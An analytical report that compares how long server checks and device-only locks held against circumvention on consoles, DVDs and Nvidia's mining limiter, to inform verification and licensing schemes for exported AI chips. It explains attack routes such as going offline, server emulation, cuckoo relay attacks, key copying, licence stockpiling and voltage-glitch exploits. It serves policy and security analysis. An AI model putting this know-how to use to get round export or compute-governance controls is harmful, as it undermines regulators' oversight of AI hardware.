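# Server checks and device-only locks: which held longer, and what that means for AI chips that report to a verifier

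## Kinds of check and what each can force

Many products restrict what their owners can do with them. A games console runs only the games its maker has approved, and some programs start only if the user has paid for them. Some of these restrictions work entirely inside the device, which runs a test and acts on the result. Others depend on a server that the vendor controls, usually reached over the internet. The vendor can use that server to block the device's connection, stop renewing its licence or ban it permanently. Customers, hobbyists and pirates have tried for decades to get round both kinds of restriction, so there is a long record of how well each held up.

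That record now matters for the chips that train and run AI systems. Governments that limit exports of these chips would like to know where they end up, and researchers have proposed that the chips report their identity or location to a verifier, which receives the reports and decides whether to accept them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes the Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require exported advanced chips to have a means of verifying their location. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Unlike the protections on consoles, games and phones, such schemes have almost no track record against people determined to beat them.

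### What the server controls

In a local check, the device runs the test and decides the outcome itself, with no network contact. In a server check, a machine the vendor controls decides the outcome. Server checks differ a good deal in strength, and the most useful way to sort them is by what the server holds that the user needs.

| Kind of check | What the server controls | What going offline does |
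|---|---|---|
| Local check | Nothing | Changes nothing |
| One-time activation | A single approval, which the device then stores | Blocks a new installation, leaves an approved one running |
| Expiring licence | Each renewal | Changes nothing until the licence lapses, then stops the device |
| Server-held function | Something the user wants | Removes that function at once, leaves the rest |
| Record of reports | Only its own file on the device | Leaves a gap in the file |

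Secure boot is a typical local check. Before the machine starts, it tests whether the firmware (the built-in software that runs first) carries the vendor's signature, and it halts startup if the signature is wrong. Nobody can forge that signature without the vendor's secret key, so attackers look for mistakes in software the vendor has already signed. Petrie (2024) points out in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* that attackers can use one flawed firmware release indefinitely on any chip last updated before that release. A vendor with a server can have it refuse any device that has not installed the repair. If this reasoning is right, a broken local check should stay broken on devices already sold, while a broken server check should sometimes recover.

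With one-time activation, the device contacts the server once, stores the approval it receives, and afterwards checks only the stored copy. The server can count the uses of a purchase code and refuse activation when there have been too many. It can't revoke an approval the device has already stored, so activation should last about as long as the local check that guards that approval.

An expiring licence lapses after a fixed period unless the server renews it. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes such "operating licenses" for AI chips, with a periodically renewed key that the chip needs to run. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that current hardware has no such mechanism. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists three parts: the licence,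 a meter that tracks use, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the allowance is gone. In Petrie's 2024 design, the licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number so that the chip can reject a used licence, and grants a number of clock cycles. His sample licence grants 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which a chip running at an illustrative 1.5 gigahertz would use up in a little under eight days. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports a scheme in which a chip with a lapsed licence falls back to 1% of its performance.

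An expiring licence combines a server check with a local one. The server controls renewal, but the device has to carry out the halt. Petrie's list of possible attacks includes tampering with the meter, using the chip in ways that avoid the comparison between meter and allowance, and disabling the halt. An attacker can do all of these without forging a licence or accessing a server, so an expiring licence can be no stronger than its local check.

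A server-held function is something the user wants that exists only on the vendor's server, such as online play, saved data or part of a computation. The device doesn't have to enforce anything, because the user can't get the function if the server doesn't provide it.

The weakest server checks only keep a record. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls, could periodically ask exporters or users to have their chips contact the nearest reference server. A chip that never does so still works normally. The check has force only if people read the record and then send an inspector or refuse the next sale, and they can't tell from a gap in the record whether the chip has been smuggled, has broken down or sits behind a strict firewall. CNAS likewise separates "verification", in which a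 user makes claims that others can check, from operating licences, which it treats as the means of enforcement. The weaker arrangements are also closer to ready. Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and finds that most of the highly feasible ones offer monitoring or administrative measures, while hardware off-switches still need research.

### One exchange, step by step

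Server checks on a device's identity mostly follow one pattern. Each device contains a device key, a secret that lets it prove its identity. The secret has a public partner that anyone may hold, and a signature made with the secret key passes a test against the public one. An attestation is a statement, signed with a device key, about what the device is and what software it runs. The exchange goes like this:

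1. The server picks a fresh random number, which engineers call a nonce, and sends it to the device.
2. The device gathers facts about itself, such as a cryptographic fingerprint of its firmware, adds the nonce, and signs the whole with its device key.
3. The device returns the signed statement, together with certificates in which the manufacturer vouches for the matching public key.
4. The server tests whether the nonce is the one it has just sent, whether the signature fits the public key, and whether the certificates lead back to the manufacturer. It also looks the key up in a list of banned or revoked keys.
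5. The server compares the fingerprint with the approved versions, and then accepts the device or turns it away.

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, which run much of the world's AI, can already send signed reports to a verifier. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the feature, describes the process. Nvidia fuses an identity key into each GPU. At start-up the GPU combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which signs the reports. The identity key signs a certificate for that second key. The verifier receives a chain of five certificates and replaces the topmost with its own copy, so that a corrupted driver cannot substitute a false one. It then checks with an Nvidia service whether any of the certificates has been revoked. The report contains 64 measurement records, which the verifier compares with reference values from another Nvidia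 service.

The GPU exchange is short enough that a server could repeat it every hour. *EnclaveX* (2026) timed it together with the matching exchange for the main processor and found a mean of 1.16 seconds over 100 runs. The test ran on a single machine, without network delay, and left out some of the verification steps.

In Nvidia's arrangement, the verifier runs on behalf of the customer, who wants to know that a cloud operator is providing a genuine GPU in a protected state. But when an export regulator runs the same check on the same chip, the customer may be the one with a reason to cheat.

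The nonce prevents replay. An attacker could otherwise record one good attestation, modify the device, and send the recording in response to every later request. Because the server sends a new number each time, the recording contains an old number and fails. The numbers must be long enough that they practically never repeat. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, calculates that a random 128-bit number would match one from 36 trillion earlier licences with a probability of about 10<sup>-25</sup>. The RFC Editor's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference document for internet engineers, describes two other ways to show that an attestation is recent. The device can add a timestamp from a trustworthy clock, or a third party can broadcast markers that divide time into periods. The nonce's advantage is that only the verifier needs to keep time.

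The nonce shows only that the signature is recent. According to the RFC Editor's document, the device may have produced the signed facts long before, for example at start-up, and kept them until somebody asked. If an attacker took over a machine an hour after it started with approved software, the machine could still sign a new statement containing the facts recorded at start-up. Even a current statement can go out of date immediately after the device makes it.

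A valid signature proves only that whoever replied could use the key, not that the statement is true. In an intact device, the part that measures the software and guards the key is separate from the software it measures. If an attacker extracts the key, any computer can sign anything with it, so the RFC Editor's document treats protecting the key, both in the factory and in the device, as a condition of the whole scheme. The manufacturer's certificate does not help with this, because the stolen key is genuine.

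### When no answer comes

A device fails open if it keeps working when it cannot reach the server, and fails closed if it stops. Web browsers faced this choice with certificates, the files used to verify a website's identity. The issuer can revoke a certificate when a site loses control of its key, and a browser can check with the issuer's server whether a certificate is still valid. If the server doesn't answer, the browser can either reject the certificate, which the security engineer Adam Langley calls "hard-fail" on his blog ImperialViolet (2014), or accept it, which he calls "soft-fail". He reports that everyone chose soft-fail.

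If a browser accepts a certificate when the revocation check gets no answer, an attacker who can intercept a user's traffic can usually defeat the check by blocking it. ImperialViolet (2012) compared such checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", since they nearly always work except during an attack. Browsers tolerate this weakness because, if they required an answer, one certificate issuer's broken server could take out huge sections of the web (ImperialViolet, 2011).

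A server check that fails open, letting the device keep working when it can't reach the server, is less effective on a restricted device than in a browser. The browser's user wants the check to work, but the owner of a modified console or a smuggled chip wants it to fail and can unplug the cable. Such a check is no obstacle to an owner who is willing to stay offline. A check that fails closed does hinder that owner, but it also stops honest customers whenever the vendor's server or their own connection goes down.

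An expiring licence fails open until a set date and fails closed after it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that an AI chip fail closed, making itself inoperable if it cannot confirm that it is authorised or if its licence runs out. Petrie's 2025 paper explains that a chip has to stop when it receives no signal, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. The chips he proposes would start with an allowance of zero each time they power up and would need a recent "on" signal to do any work.

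### Three ways past a server

Someone who wants to defeat a server check can use the device without the server, impersonate the server, or give it the identity of a device it accepts.

Bypassing the server is the easiest attack where it works. If the device keeps working when it can't reach the server (the check "fails open"), the attacker can simply disconnect it. If the device stops working (the check "fails closed"), the attacker has to change the part of the device that requests permission or acts on the reply. How easy that is depends on the device, and the vendor's server can't help prevent it.

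In server emulation, a program under the user's control gives the replies that the vendor's server would have given. The games columnist Shamus (2010) explains in *Impossible (to beat) DRM* that this is often straightforward because, in most systems, the protected program sends a request and the server responds. An observer can note which response follows which request and write a program that gives the same responses.

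Vendors can close this route with signatures. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that hold the licence provider's public key in memory that nobody can alter, so that a counterfeit licence fails the check. Petrie's 2025 design also prevents the reuse of old licences by reversing the exchange. The chip generates the random number, and the authoriser signs a licence valid only for that number. An emulator cannot produce the signature. An attacker can still steal the authoriser's secret key, which would open every chip that trusts it, or replace the public key inside the device. But an attacker who can replace that key could also remove the check, and so has little need for an emulator.

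An attacker can present a good device's identity by getting an approved device to answer the server's questions. Parno named this the cuckoo attack in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform*. *Catching the Cuckoo* (Fink et al., 2017) describes a corrupt machine forwarding the challenge to another machine that can give the expected answer. Parno's example was the Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip found in many PCs. Its certificate guarantees that a key belongs to some genuine module, but not that the module is in the computer being checked. The victim in that example was a user whose own PC carried malware. An owner who is the attacker doesn't need malware, only one unmodified device to answer the challenge.

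The attacker can relay the questions to that device or copy its key. Relaying ties up a genuine device and adds a delay, since no signal travels faster than light, so a verifier might detect it by timing the replies. Parno found this hopeless for the modules of his day, which took half a second or more to sign. Light can circle the earth about four times in half a second, so the relay's delay was too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in signing time. Copying the key removes the need for a relay. In the case O'Gara and colleagues describe, which is the one that matters for exports, an owner who can copy a chip's key into a second chip can leave the second one in a permitted country to answer the location checks.

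The server still has one advantage against copies. If a hundred machines share an identity, banning one key blocks them all, and their owner has to find another genuine device. The case histories are therefore worth checking for the price of valid identities and how quickly vendors notice duplicates.

### Permission and function

Suppose a game checks with a server before it runs, and the server returns yes or no. The player's computer already has everything the game needs to run. The instruction that reads the server's answer is also part of the game, so an attacker with enough patience can find it and make the game run either way. Strong cryptography on the connection can guarantee that a "yes" came from the vendor, but it can't stop an attacker from bypassing the check on their own computer.

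Deleting the request does not defeat a server-held function, because the program still lacks what the server would have sent. Shamus imagined a single-player game that kept its scripts on the server, including where each character stands and which key opens which door. The scripts had taken a small team months to write. To play without the server, a cracker would have to redo that work or play through every possible situation and record what the server sent. He also thought a server would be much harder to copy if it sent data unprompted instead of answering requests. He predicted only that such a system would hold for months, compared with about six weeks for a real one from the games publisher Ubisoft.

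He partly acknowledges a limit to this argument. Scripts are fixed, so once one person has copied them from the server, everyone can use the copy. A match against live opponents or a computation on new data has to be produced each time, so anyone who wants it without the vendor must run a substitute service and, for a match, find people to play there. Among server-held functions, the fixed ones are therefore likely to be defeated first. The vendor also has to keep the server running for as long as honest customers expect the product to work.

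An AI chip does the computation its user wants on the chip itself, so a licence only gives permission to run and supplies nothing the computation needs, however good its cryptography. Petrie's 2025 design tries to compensate for this in the circuitry, with thousands of small blocks that each withhold an essential step, such as an addition or the routing of data, until a valid licence arrives. An attacker would have to remove thousands of tests without damaging the useful circuits beside them. This may be very difficult, but the obstacle is still entirely on the chip.

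### How far a licence lets a disconnected device run

An expiring licence limits how long a device can keep running after it loses contact. Suppose a licence lasts for a period T, and each device renews only when its licence runs out and loses contact at a random moment. The time left on the licence is then equally likely to be anything from zero to T, so the device keeps running for T/2 on average and T at most.

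For example, if 10,000 chips with 14-day licences all disappear, they can deliver at most 10,000 × 14 = 140,000 chip-days of work, and about 70,000 on average. Denuvo, an anti-piracy system for PC games, has moved to the same 14-day interval. With one-time activation and five years of useful life left, the same chips would deliver 18.25 million chip-days. The licence cuts the loss to less than 1% of that.

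If devices renew their T-day licences every R days, with R shorter than T, the time left when a device disappears is between T − R and T, with a mean of T − R/2. Chips that renew 14-day licences every seven days would keep running for 10.5 days on average after disappearing. The maximum is still T, and that is the figure to use for deliberate diversion, because an owner who plans the disappearance will get nearly all of it by renewing just beforehand.

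Renewing early protects chips against server failures. If chips renew only at expiry, a one-day failure of the licence server affects every chip whose licence ends that day, which is one in 14, or about 714 of the 10,000. Chips that renew with seven days to spare would keep working through any failure shorter than a week. Petrie's 2025 paper recommends licences that last for days so that operators have time to restore contact by other means, if necessary by carrying the files on a storage device. A shorter T limits what a thief can take, but it also lets smaller faults disrupt honest users.

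Petrie's 2024 paper points out that owners could stockpile licences and keep using chips after approvals stop. A chip with k unused licences in reserve can run for up to (k + 1)T, so three spare licences per chip would raise the illustrative ceiling from 140,000 chip-days to 560,000. As a defence, Petrie suggests issuing new licences only to chips that can attest that they have used up their old ones.

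A licence counted in clock cycles also has no fixed expiry date. In the 2024 design, a chip that is switched off loses the rest of a partly used licence but keeps any unused ones, so someone could store it and use those licences a year later. The entire calculation also assumes that the device stops when it should. If an attacker disables the halt, T no longer matters, and the loss is the rest of the chip's working life.

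### When a ban deters

A ban is a server's lasting refusal to serve a particular device or account. It takes away a service and leaves the device working, so its power lies in what owners expect to lose. Let p be the probability that the vendor catches and bans a modified device, V the value its owner places on the lost service, and G the gain from modifying. For an owner who weighs such things, the ban deters only if

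p × V > G.

Suppose a console owner would save $150 on games by modifying the console (G) and values online play at $300 (V). The ban deters this person if the chance of being caught is above one half. At 40%, the expected loss is $120, which is less than the $150 saved, but at 80% it rises to $240. No detection rate deters someone whose V is smaller than G, such as a person who only plays alone and so has a V of zero.

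The price of a replacement console limits V. If the ban attaches to the console and a new one costs $200, the owner cannot lose more than $200, and the detection rate needed rises from 50% to 75%. Some owners will keep one console for each purpose and lose nothing. Microsoft's bans of modified consoles from Xbox Live, its online gaming service, are a test of how many owners were in each position.

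For a smuggled AI chip, V looks small, since the buyer wants computation and the chip already provides it. Regulators might try to raise V by making a firmware update a condition of keeping the warranty or of favourable treatment in later export applications, as Petrie suggested in a 2024 paper. That would give a legitimate company something to lose, but a buyer who got the chips from a smuggler probably has no warranty and does not expect to apply.

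### Three times to measure

Accounts of a broken protection tend to give a single date, and two accounts of the same protection can give different ones without either being wrong. Three separate times are worth measuring, each counted from the day the protection went on sale:

1. the time until somebody could use the device or program offline without permission;
2. the time until a modified device could pass the server check;
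3. the time until either of these was cheap and widespread.

The gap between them can be large. A program that runs without its server may still be unable to log in to it, so the first time may be weeks and the second years. A laboratory may do either with costly equipment and a device it can destroy, which shows that it is possible but is little evidence of how many customers will do it. For a vendor worried about lost sales, the third time usually matters most. A regulator worried about 10,000 chips in one warehouse might also have to care about an expensive method, if it works on every chip and not just the one in the laboratory.

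Not all of these times exist for every kind of check. A purely local check has no server to pass. Where the server only keeps a record, the first time is zero, because the device never needed permission. For an expiring licence, the first time should end only when a device runs past the expiry date, because the vendor allowed use until then. For a function held on the server, it ends when somebody has rebuilt enough of the function to be useful, and people will disagree about when that happened.

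The starting date can also be disputed. A console may go unmodified for years because its maker let hobbyists run their own programs on it, or because few people owned one. A long time on the first clock then reflects a lack of interest as much as a strong lock. If nobody had broken a protection by the time its vendor switched off the servers, we know only the minimum time it could have held. Leaving it out of the comparison, or recording that minimum as the time of a break, would be a mistake.

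## Locks that work without a network: how long they held

Local checks have lasted from a few weeks to more than twelve years. The table lists eleven public breaks of five products: DVDs, three games consoles and a line of graphics cards. Each interval starts on the day the product first went on sale anywhere, which for DVDs is when the first players went on sale in Japan. Most intervals are rounded to the nearest month.

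| Lock | On sale | Public break | Interval | What the break allowed | Could an update close it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD encryption | Nov 1996 | Oct 1999 | 35 months | Copying films | No |
| Xbox 360 disc drive | Nov 2005 | Mar 2006 | 4 months | Playing copied games | In part |
| Xbox 360 hypervisor | Nov 2005 | Dec 2006 | 13 months | Running any program | Yes, in Jan 2007 |
| Xbox 360 boot process | Nov 2005 | Aug 2011 | 69 months | Running any program, even on updated consoles | Not for long |
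| PlayStation 3 hypervisor | Nov 2006 | Jan 2010 | 38 months | Reading protected memory | Sony removed the feature it relied on |
| PlayStation 3 USB port | Nov 2006 | Aug 2010 | 45 months | Playing copied games | Yes |
| PlayStation 3 signing keys | Nov 2006 | Dec 2010 | 50 months | Signing programs as Sony | Only in later firmware |
| Nvidia limiter, Nvidia's own driver | Feb 2021 | Mar 2021 | 18 days | Full-speed mining in some set-ups | Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies remained |
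| Nvidia limiter, outside software | Feb 2021 | May 2022 | 14 months | Full-speed mining on most cards | Mining ended four months later |
| Xbox One apps area | Nov 2013 | Jul 2024 | 128 months | Control of the part that runs apps | Yes, within about a month |
| Xbox One boot ROM | Nov 2013 | Mar 2026 | 147 months | Control of the whole console | No |

The longest-lasting device-only lock held more than 200 times as long as the shortest-lasting one before it was first broken. So knowing that a check runs inside the device helps very little in predicting how long it will last. Where the weak point was and whether the maker could repair it mattered more.

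### Ways round the main lock

DVD encryption was the only one of the five locks that involved no network. Film studios scrambled their discs with the Content Scramble System, and every licensed player contained a secret key to unlock them. In October 1999 the Norwegian teenager Jon Lech Johansen and two collaborators released DeCSS, a program that decrypted the films. They had a key from a software player whose maker had failed to hide it.

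The studios could have left that player's key off future discs, although the key would still have opened every disc already sold. But the cipher was also weak, and within weeks the programmer Frank Stevenson showed how to recover a disc's key without any player's key, in well under a minute on a home computer. The break was permanent because nobody could send a stronger cipher to the discs and players already in people's homes.

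The Xbox 360 went on sale in America on 22 November 2005, according to Copetti, and had far better cryptography. It ran only programs that Microsoft had signed. But it relied on its disc drive to report whether a disc was an original, and owners could replace the drive's firmware. DeBusschere and McCambridge (2012) write in *Modern Game Console Exploitation* that hackers found this "almost immediately". Hobbyists demonstrated a modified drive in March 2006 and released the firmware that May. The firmware let owners play pirated games, but the console still checked signatures, so a copied game had to match the original exactly, and the firmware didn't help owners run Linux. Microsoft later banned many of these consoles from Xbox Live.

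Nvidia's limiter is the closest of the five to a restriction on AI chips, because it targeted a particular kind of computation on a graphics card. The GeForce RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February 2021 with a feature that roughly halved its speed when it detected mining for the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia hoped this would lead miners to leave the cards for gamers, and said that a secure handshake between the chip, its firmware and the driver would stop anyone removing the limit. About 18 days later, Nvidia itself published a test driver without the limit. It withdrew the driver, but people who had downloaded it kept their copies, and cards already sold still accepted it.

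Nvidia then sold revised cards that needed newer drivers. Mining programs recovered about 70% of the full speed on these by August 2021, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored all of it on most models. That was 14 months after the first launch, which seems poor compared with the consoles, but Ethereum stopped using mining altogether in September 2022, less than 19 months after the launch. Leaving aside the leaked driver and the partial workarounds, the limiter slowed mining to some degree for about three quarters of the time in which it mattered. A regulator might accept a similar figure for a chip that goes out of date in a few years, but a film studio that expects to sell the same film for decades couldn't.

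### Consoles that could be repaired

The Xbox 360 relied on its hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath the operating system and decides which code may run. icode4.coffee's *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2* calls it one of the most secure pieces of code Microsoft has written, with only one known software bug before the author's discovery. Free60's *The JTAG / SMC Hack* explains that Microsoft introduced that bug in a system update after the console's launch. The faulty code checked only half of a long number but then used all of it, so a number that passed the check could send the processor to a forbidden location.

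Hackers demonstrated the result in public on 30 December 2006, and Microsoft released a repair on 9 January 2007. Consoles received the repair when they connected to Xbox Live. To stop owners from going back to an older version, each update could burn tiny fuses inside the processor, which let the console tell that the older version was out of date. Owners who had stayed offline still had a vulnerable console, but they had to give it up if they wanted to play online.

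The hackers therefore looked for a way to reinstall the old, faulty version on repaired consoles. One method exploited the time the console took to check a 16-byte value. If such a check stops at the first wrong byte, its timing shows how many bytes are right, and an attacker can find them one at a time. That takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, while guessing all 16 bytes together could take about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>. Microsoft changed the comparison so that its timing no longer revealed this. Free60 describes a later method, from 2009, that worked on every type of Xbox 360 then available unless the console had that summer's update.

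In 2011 a hacker called GliGli finally broke into updated consoles, using a brief electrical pulse at the right moment to make the processor accept a program it should have rejected. This method, called a glitch attack, needed no mistake in the software. According to DeBusschere and McCambridge, most hobbyists had assumed it would be too difficult or expensive. The attack also worked on the redesigned console that Microsoft had started selling in 2010.

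Nobody publicly broke Sony's PlayStation 3 for more than three years. DeBusschere and McCambridge report a popular explanation, which is that Sony let owners install Linux through a feature called OtherOS, so the people most able to attack the console had less reason to. This is plausible, but OtherOS also gave them a place to start. In January 2010 George Hotz, already known for unlocking iPhones, used it together with an electrical disturbance to reach memory that the hypervisor should have protected. This didn't let anyone play copied games. Sony removed OtherOS that April, and in August a USB device that did allow copied games appeared, at first for $100 to $130. Others soon worked out how the device functioned, so its price didn't remain a barrier for long.

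In December 2010 the group fail0verflow showed that Sony had also made a basic mistake with its signatures. Sony's signing method needs a new random number for every signature, but Sony had used the same one each time. Each signature gives an equation with two unknowns, the random number and the secret key, so with two signatures that share the random number, anyone can solve for the key with school algebra. Anyone with the key could sign a program that existing consoles would accept as Sony's own.

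Sony made later firmware harder to attack, but owners could return to an older version more easily than on the Xbox 360, because the PlayStation 3 had no fuses like those in Microsoft's console. DeBusschere and McCambridge concluded in March 2012 that every PlayStation 3 sold up to the end of 2011 was still vulnerable.

### The Xbox One

Microsoft released the Xbox One in November 2013. Its engineers had learned from the glitch attack on the previous console and assumed that the owner would open the case. *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019) describes a design in which the main chip trusts nothing it reads from the hard drive, flash storage or even working memory. A small security processor inside the chip starts first and checks each later piece of software before letting it run.

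Most of those later pieces are replaceable. The abstract of RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) calls them "disposable", because the keys change between versions and an attacker who breaks one version can't use that break to decrypt the next. The exception is the boot ROM, the first code that the security processor runs. It has only about 19 kilobytes of program code, and the factory builds it permanently into the silicon, so Microsoft could never update it.

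The first public break came in July 2024, when an exploit called Collateral Damage gave owners control of one of the replaceable parts, the area of the console that runs apps. Its developers said this wasn't a jailbreak, meaning a general removal of the maker's restrictions. De Meo notes in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* that owners could already run their own programs in the same area by switching on Microsoft's developer mode. Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024) describes a separate method of copying games off a console through a flaw in one game. Local checks had failed, but Microsoft used the network to limit the damage. By mid-August it had repaired the flaw behind Collateral Damage and removed the app that the exploit needed from its store.

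In March 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented Bliss, an attack on the boot ROM itself. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* describes two brief drops in the chip's voltage. One makes the security processor skip the step that separates protected memory from the rest. The other disturbs the copying of data from storage, so the processor starts running data the attacker put there. At that point the console hasn't yet checked any signatures or prepared its decryption keys, so the attacker controls everything that follows. Gaasedelen says no update can repair the flaw, and Schneier (2026) repeats this in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*.

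Each voltage drop works about once in a hundred tries, so both work together about once in 10,000. If the tries are independent, an attacker needs 10,000 on average and about 30,000 for a 95% chance of success. At an illustrative one try per second, 10,000 tries would take just under three hours and 30,000 a little over eight. Finding the right timing was much harder. It took millions of trial runs, and each million would take more than eleven days at the same pace. Gaasedelen also had to build his own instruments, because Microsoft had disabled the usual means of seeing what the chip was doing and had added random delays to make it harder to time.

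Much of that work doesn't have to be repeated. TechSpot mentions speculation that developers could turn Bliss into a chip that owners solder into the console, as happened with the Xbox 360 glitch. But Bliss covers only the original 2013 model. Pure Xbox (2026) excludes the later Xbox One S and Xbox One X, and *Hardening with Hardware* (Weston, 2018) lists glitch protection among the Xbox One X's features.

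Even on the 2013 model, someone who controls the console may not gain lasting access to Microsoft's servers. The forum commenter mike_hearn argues that a server could still recognise the old model and that Microsoft could add more tests, leaving modified consoles in "a constant game of catch-up". This is only one commenter's opinion, and the tests would have to let honest owners of the same model through. The console ran without permission after 147 months, but nobody yet knows how long it will take for a modified one to pass the server check reliably.

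The Xbox One's boot ROM is the strongest evidence in favour of local checks. Updates helped protect the rest of the console but couldn't change the boot ROM, which still kept attackers out for more than twelve years. Money and skill may partly explain this. Microsoft designed the protection into a custom chip, wrote very little code for it and planned from the start for an attacker with physical access. Nvidia, by contrast, added its limiter to a line of graphics cards already on the market.

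### Problems with the dates

All of these dates record when somebody made a break public. The people who broke the Xbox 360 hypervisor were hobbyists who wanted recognition, and they waited only about six weeks to show their method after getting it working in mid-November 2006. A smuggler with a working attack on a valuable chip would have a strong reason to keep it secret, and the public record might then show an unbroken lock for years. Lawsuits may also discourage hackers from publishing. Sony sued Hotz and members of fail0verflow, and DeBusschere and McCambridge report that both had left the scene by 2012.

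People also disagree about what counts as a break. In 2019 Chen described both the Xbox One and the PlayStation 4 as uncracked for piracy after nearly six years. That was wrong for the PlayStation 4, since some people with old firmware had been running copied games since early 2018. Sources also differ on when the PlayStation 3 key break happened. DeBusschere and McCambridge give 7 January 2011, but fail0verflow had presented it in Berlin on 29 December 2010. A difference of nine days barely affects an interval of 50 months, but it would matter a great deal for a lock that lasted days or weeks, as some versions of Denuvo did.

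People also had more reason to break some products than others. Millions of people could save money with copied Xbox 360 games, and miners could earn money with every graphics card they unlocked. Xbox One owners who only wanted to run their own programs could use developer mode instead of breaking the console, and nobody recorded how many people tried to break it or for how long. Five well-known products are far too few for an average to mean much, and the sample leaves out forgotten locks that nobody attacked.

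Updates complicate the comparison with server checks. Except for DVD encryption, every lock in the table had some software that its maker could replace after the sale, and the consoles usually received these updates over the internet. Updates fixed faults but could also introduce them, as happened with the Xbox 360 hypervisor. According to icode4.coffee, the number of kinds of requests that other software could make to that hypervisor grew from 65 at launch to 120 by the end, which nearly doubled the places where a fault could occur.

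Console makers also use their servers to get updates installed. Barr (2026) reports in *There's Only One Way the PS5 Jailbreak Wars Can End* that after a widely usable PlayStation 5 jailbreak appeared in September 2026, Sony released a fix and required it for online features. Owners could refuse the fix and keep the jailbreak, but they would lose all online features. The check that decides whether a game may start is local, but the server requirement gives owners a reason to keep that check updated. For most consoles, the table therefore measures local checks that had some help from a network, and it probably overstates how long they would have lasted alone.

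AI is another reason that new devices may not hold as long as the old ones did. Most of these breaks depended on a few people with rare skills and a lot of patience. One of them, who writes at icode4.coffee, had looked for faults in the Xbox 360 hypervisor many years earlier, found nothing important, and succeeded only after seven years of professional security work. AI can now do some of that work. *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do* (Mirchandani, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Nintendo's newest console had been jailbroken with help from OpenAI's coding system Codex, about 16 months after it went on sale. Nobody knows how long the same people would have needed without Codex, but a designer who expects a new chip to last twelve years because the Xbox One did would be relying on a record set almost entirely before attackers had such help.

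## Console bans on Xbox Live and Nintendo's network

The Xbox 360 had both a local check and a server check, so the two can be compared on the same machine. From May 2006, owners could replace the disc drive's firmware to play copied games, and Microsoft never fully stopped them. But Xbox Live ran on servers that owners couldn't alter, and Microsoft could refuse service to any console.

At first Microsoft didn't turn modified consoles away from Xbox Live. CDRinfo's *Microsoft Bans Modified Xbox 360 Consoles From Xbox LIVE* (2007) reports that the early drive firmware let people play copied games even on Xbox Live. For about a year, a modified console could pass the server check with no extra effort.

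### From the first bans to November 2009

In May 2007 Microsoft announced that consoles it had detected as modified could no longer connect to Xbox Live. Jenkins (2007), in *Modded Xbox 360s Blocked From Xbox Live*, gives cheating as the main reason. Complaints about it were rising, and Microsoft had just released a trial version of Halo 3, one of its biggest online games. Jenkins says many European owners had modified their consoles to play games sold in other countries, but Microsoft's statement made no exception for them. Forum users reported bans on consoles with both makes of drive then in use, whichever version of the modified firmware they had installed.

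Microsoft banned the console and left the owner's account alone, so the ban stayed in force when somebody else bought the console.

Another wave of bans followed in November 2008, when Xbox Live had more than 14 million members. The best-known came a year later. On 4 November 2009 Larry Hryb, Xbox Live's director of programming, wrote that Microsoft was "actively banning" consoles modified to play pirated games. Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2, the year's most eagerly awaited online game, went on sale six days later.

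Press estimates of the number of banned consoles ranged from 600,000 to one million, with the higher figure coming from the magazine InformationWeek. Xbox Live had just over 20 million members. The Register's *Microsoft boots modders off Xbox Live* (2009) calculated that the lower figure was equal to 3% of them, and the higher would be 5%. Microsoft declined to give Kotaku a number and, according to the EFF, an American digital rights group, rejected the one million estimate. The Register couldn't establish whether the bans had all come in the previous few days or over several years, so even the 600,000 may cover more than one wave.

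The timing made the ban worse for owners. The law firm Abington IP sought banned owners for a class action, arguing that Microsoft had waited until just before the new game's release to collect more subscriptions first. MTLR's *Microsoft Bans 'Modded' XBoxes from XBox Live* (2009) quotes the firm's case, in which the firm conceded that modification was "arguably" against the terms of use. MCV repeats a simpler explanation from the Guardian, that Microsoft carried out such a sweep every November.

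One banned player, a 25-year-old called Raz, told the BBC that he had known a ban was possible but hadn't heard of one in two years. BBC's *Xbox user* says he played every day after work and all day at weekends, mostly for the online games. He lost something he valued highly, and he said he wouldn't use pirated games again. But the threat hadn't deterred him, even though Microsoft had announced bans only a year earlier. A ban deters owners only if they think they are likely to be caught, and Raz greatly underestimated that chance.

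### What a banned console could still do

A banned console could no longer use Xbox Live, and its owner lost the warranty. It could still play games from disc, including pirated ones (Game Developer, 2009). Owners could recover their accounts on an unmodified console (The Escapist, *Microsoft “Unapologetic” For Sweeping Xbox Live Bans*).

The 2009 wave of bans also disabled some features unrelated to online play. Digital Trends' *Potential Fix for Banned Xbox 360s* reports that banned consoles could no longer install games on the hard drive or play media from a Windows PC, and that saved games became corrupted. These functions ran on the console itself, so Microsoft needed the console's own software to block them. Hobbyists soon began trying to undo the changes. Microsoft may have reversed one of them itself. A forum user in *What is the downside of buying a Banned XBox 360?* (2010) thought,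 but wasn't sure, that an update that April had restored hard-drive installation.

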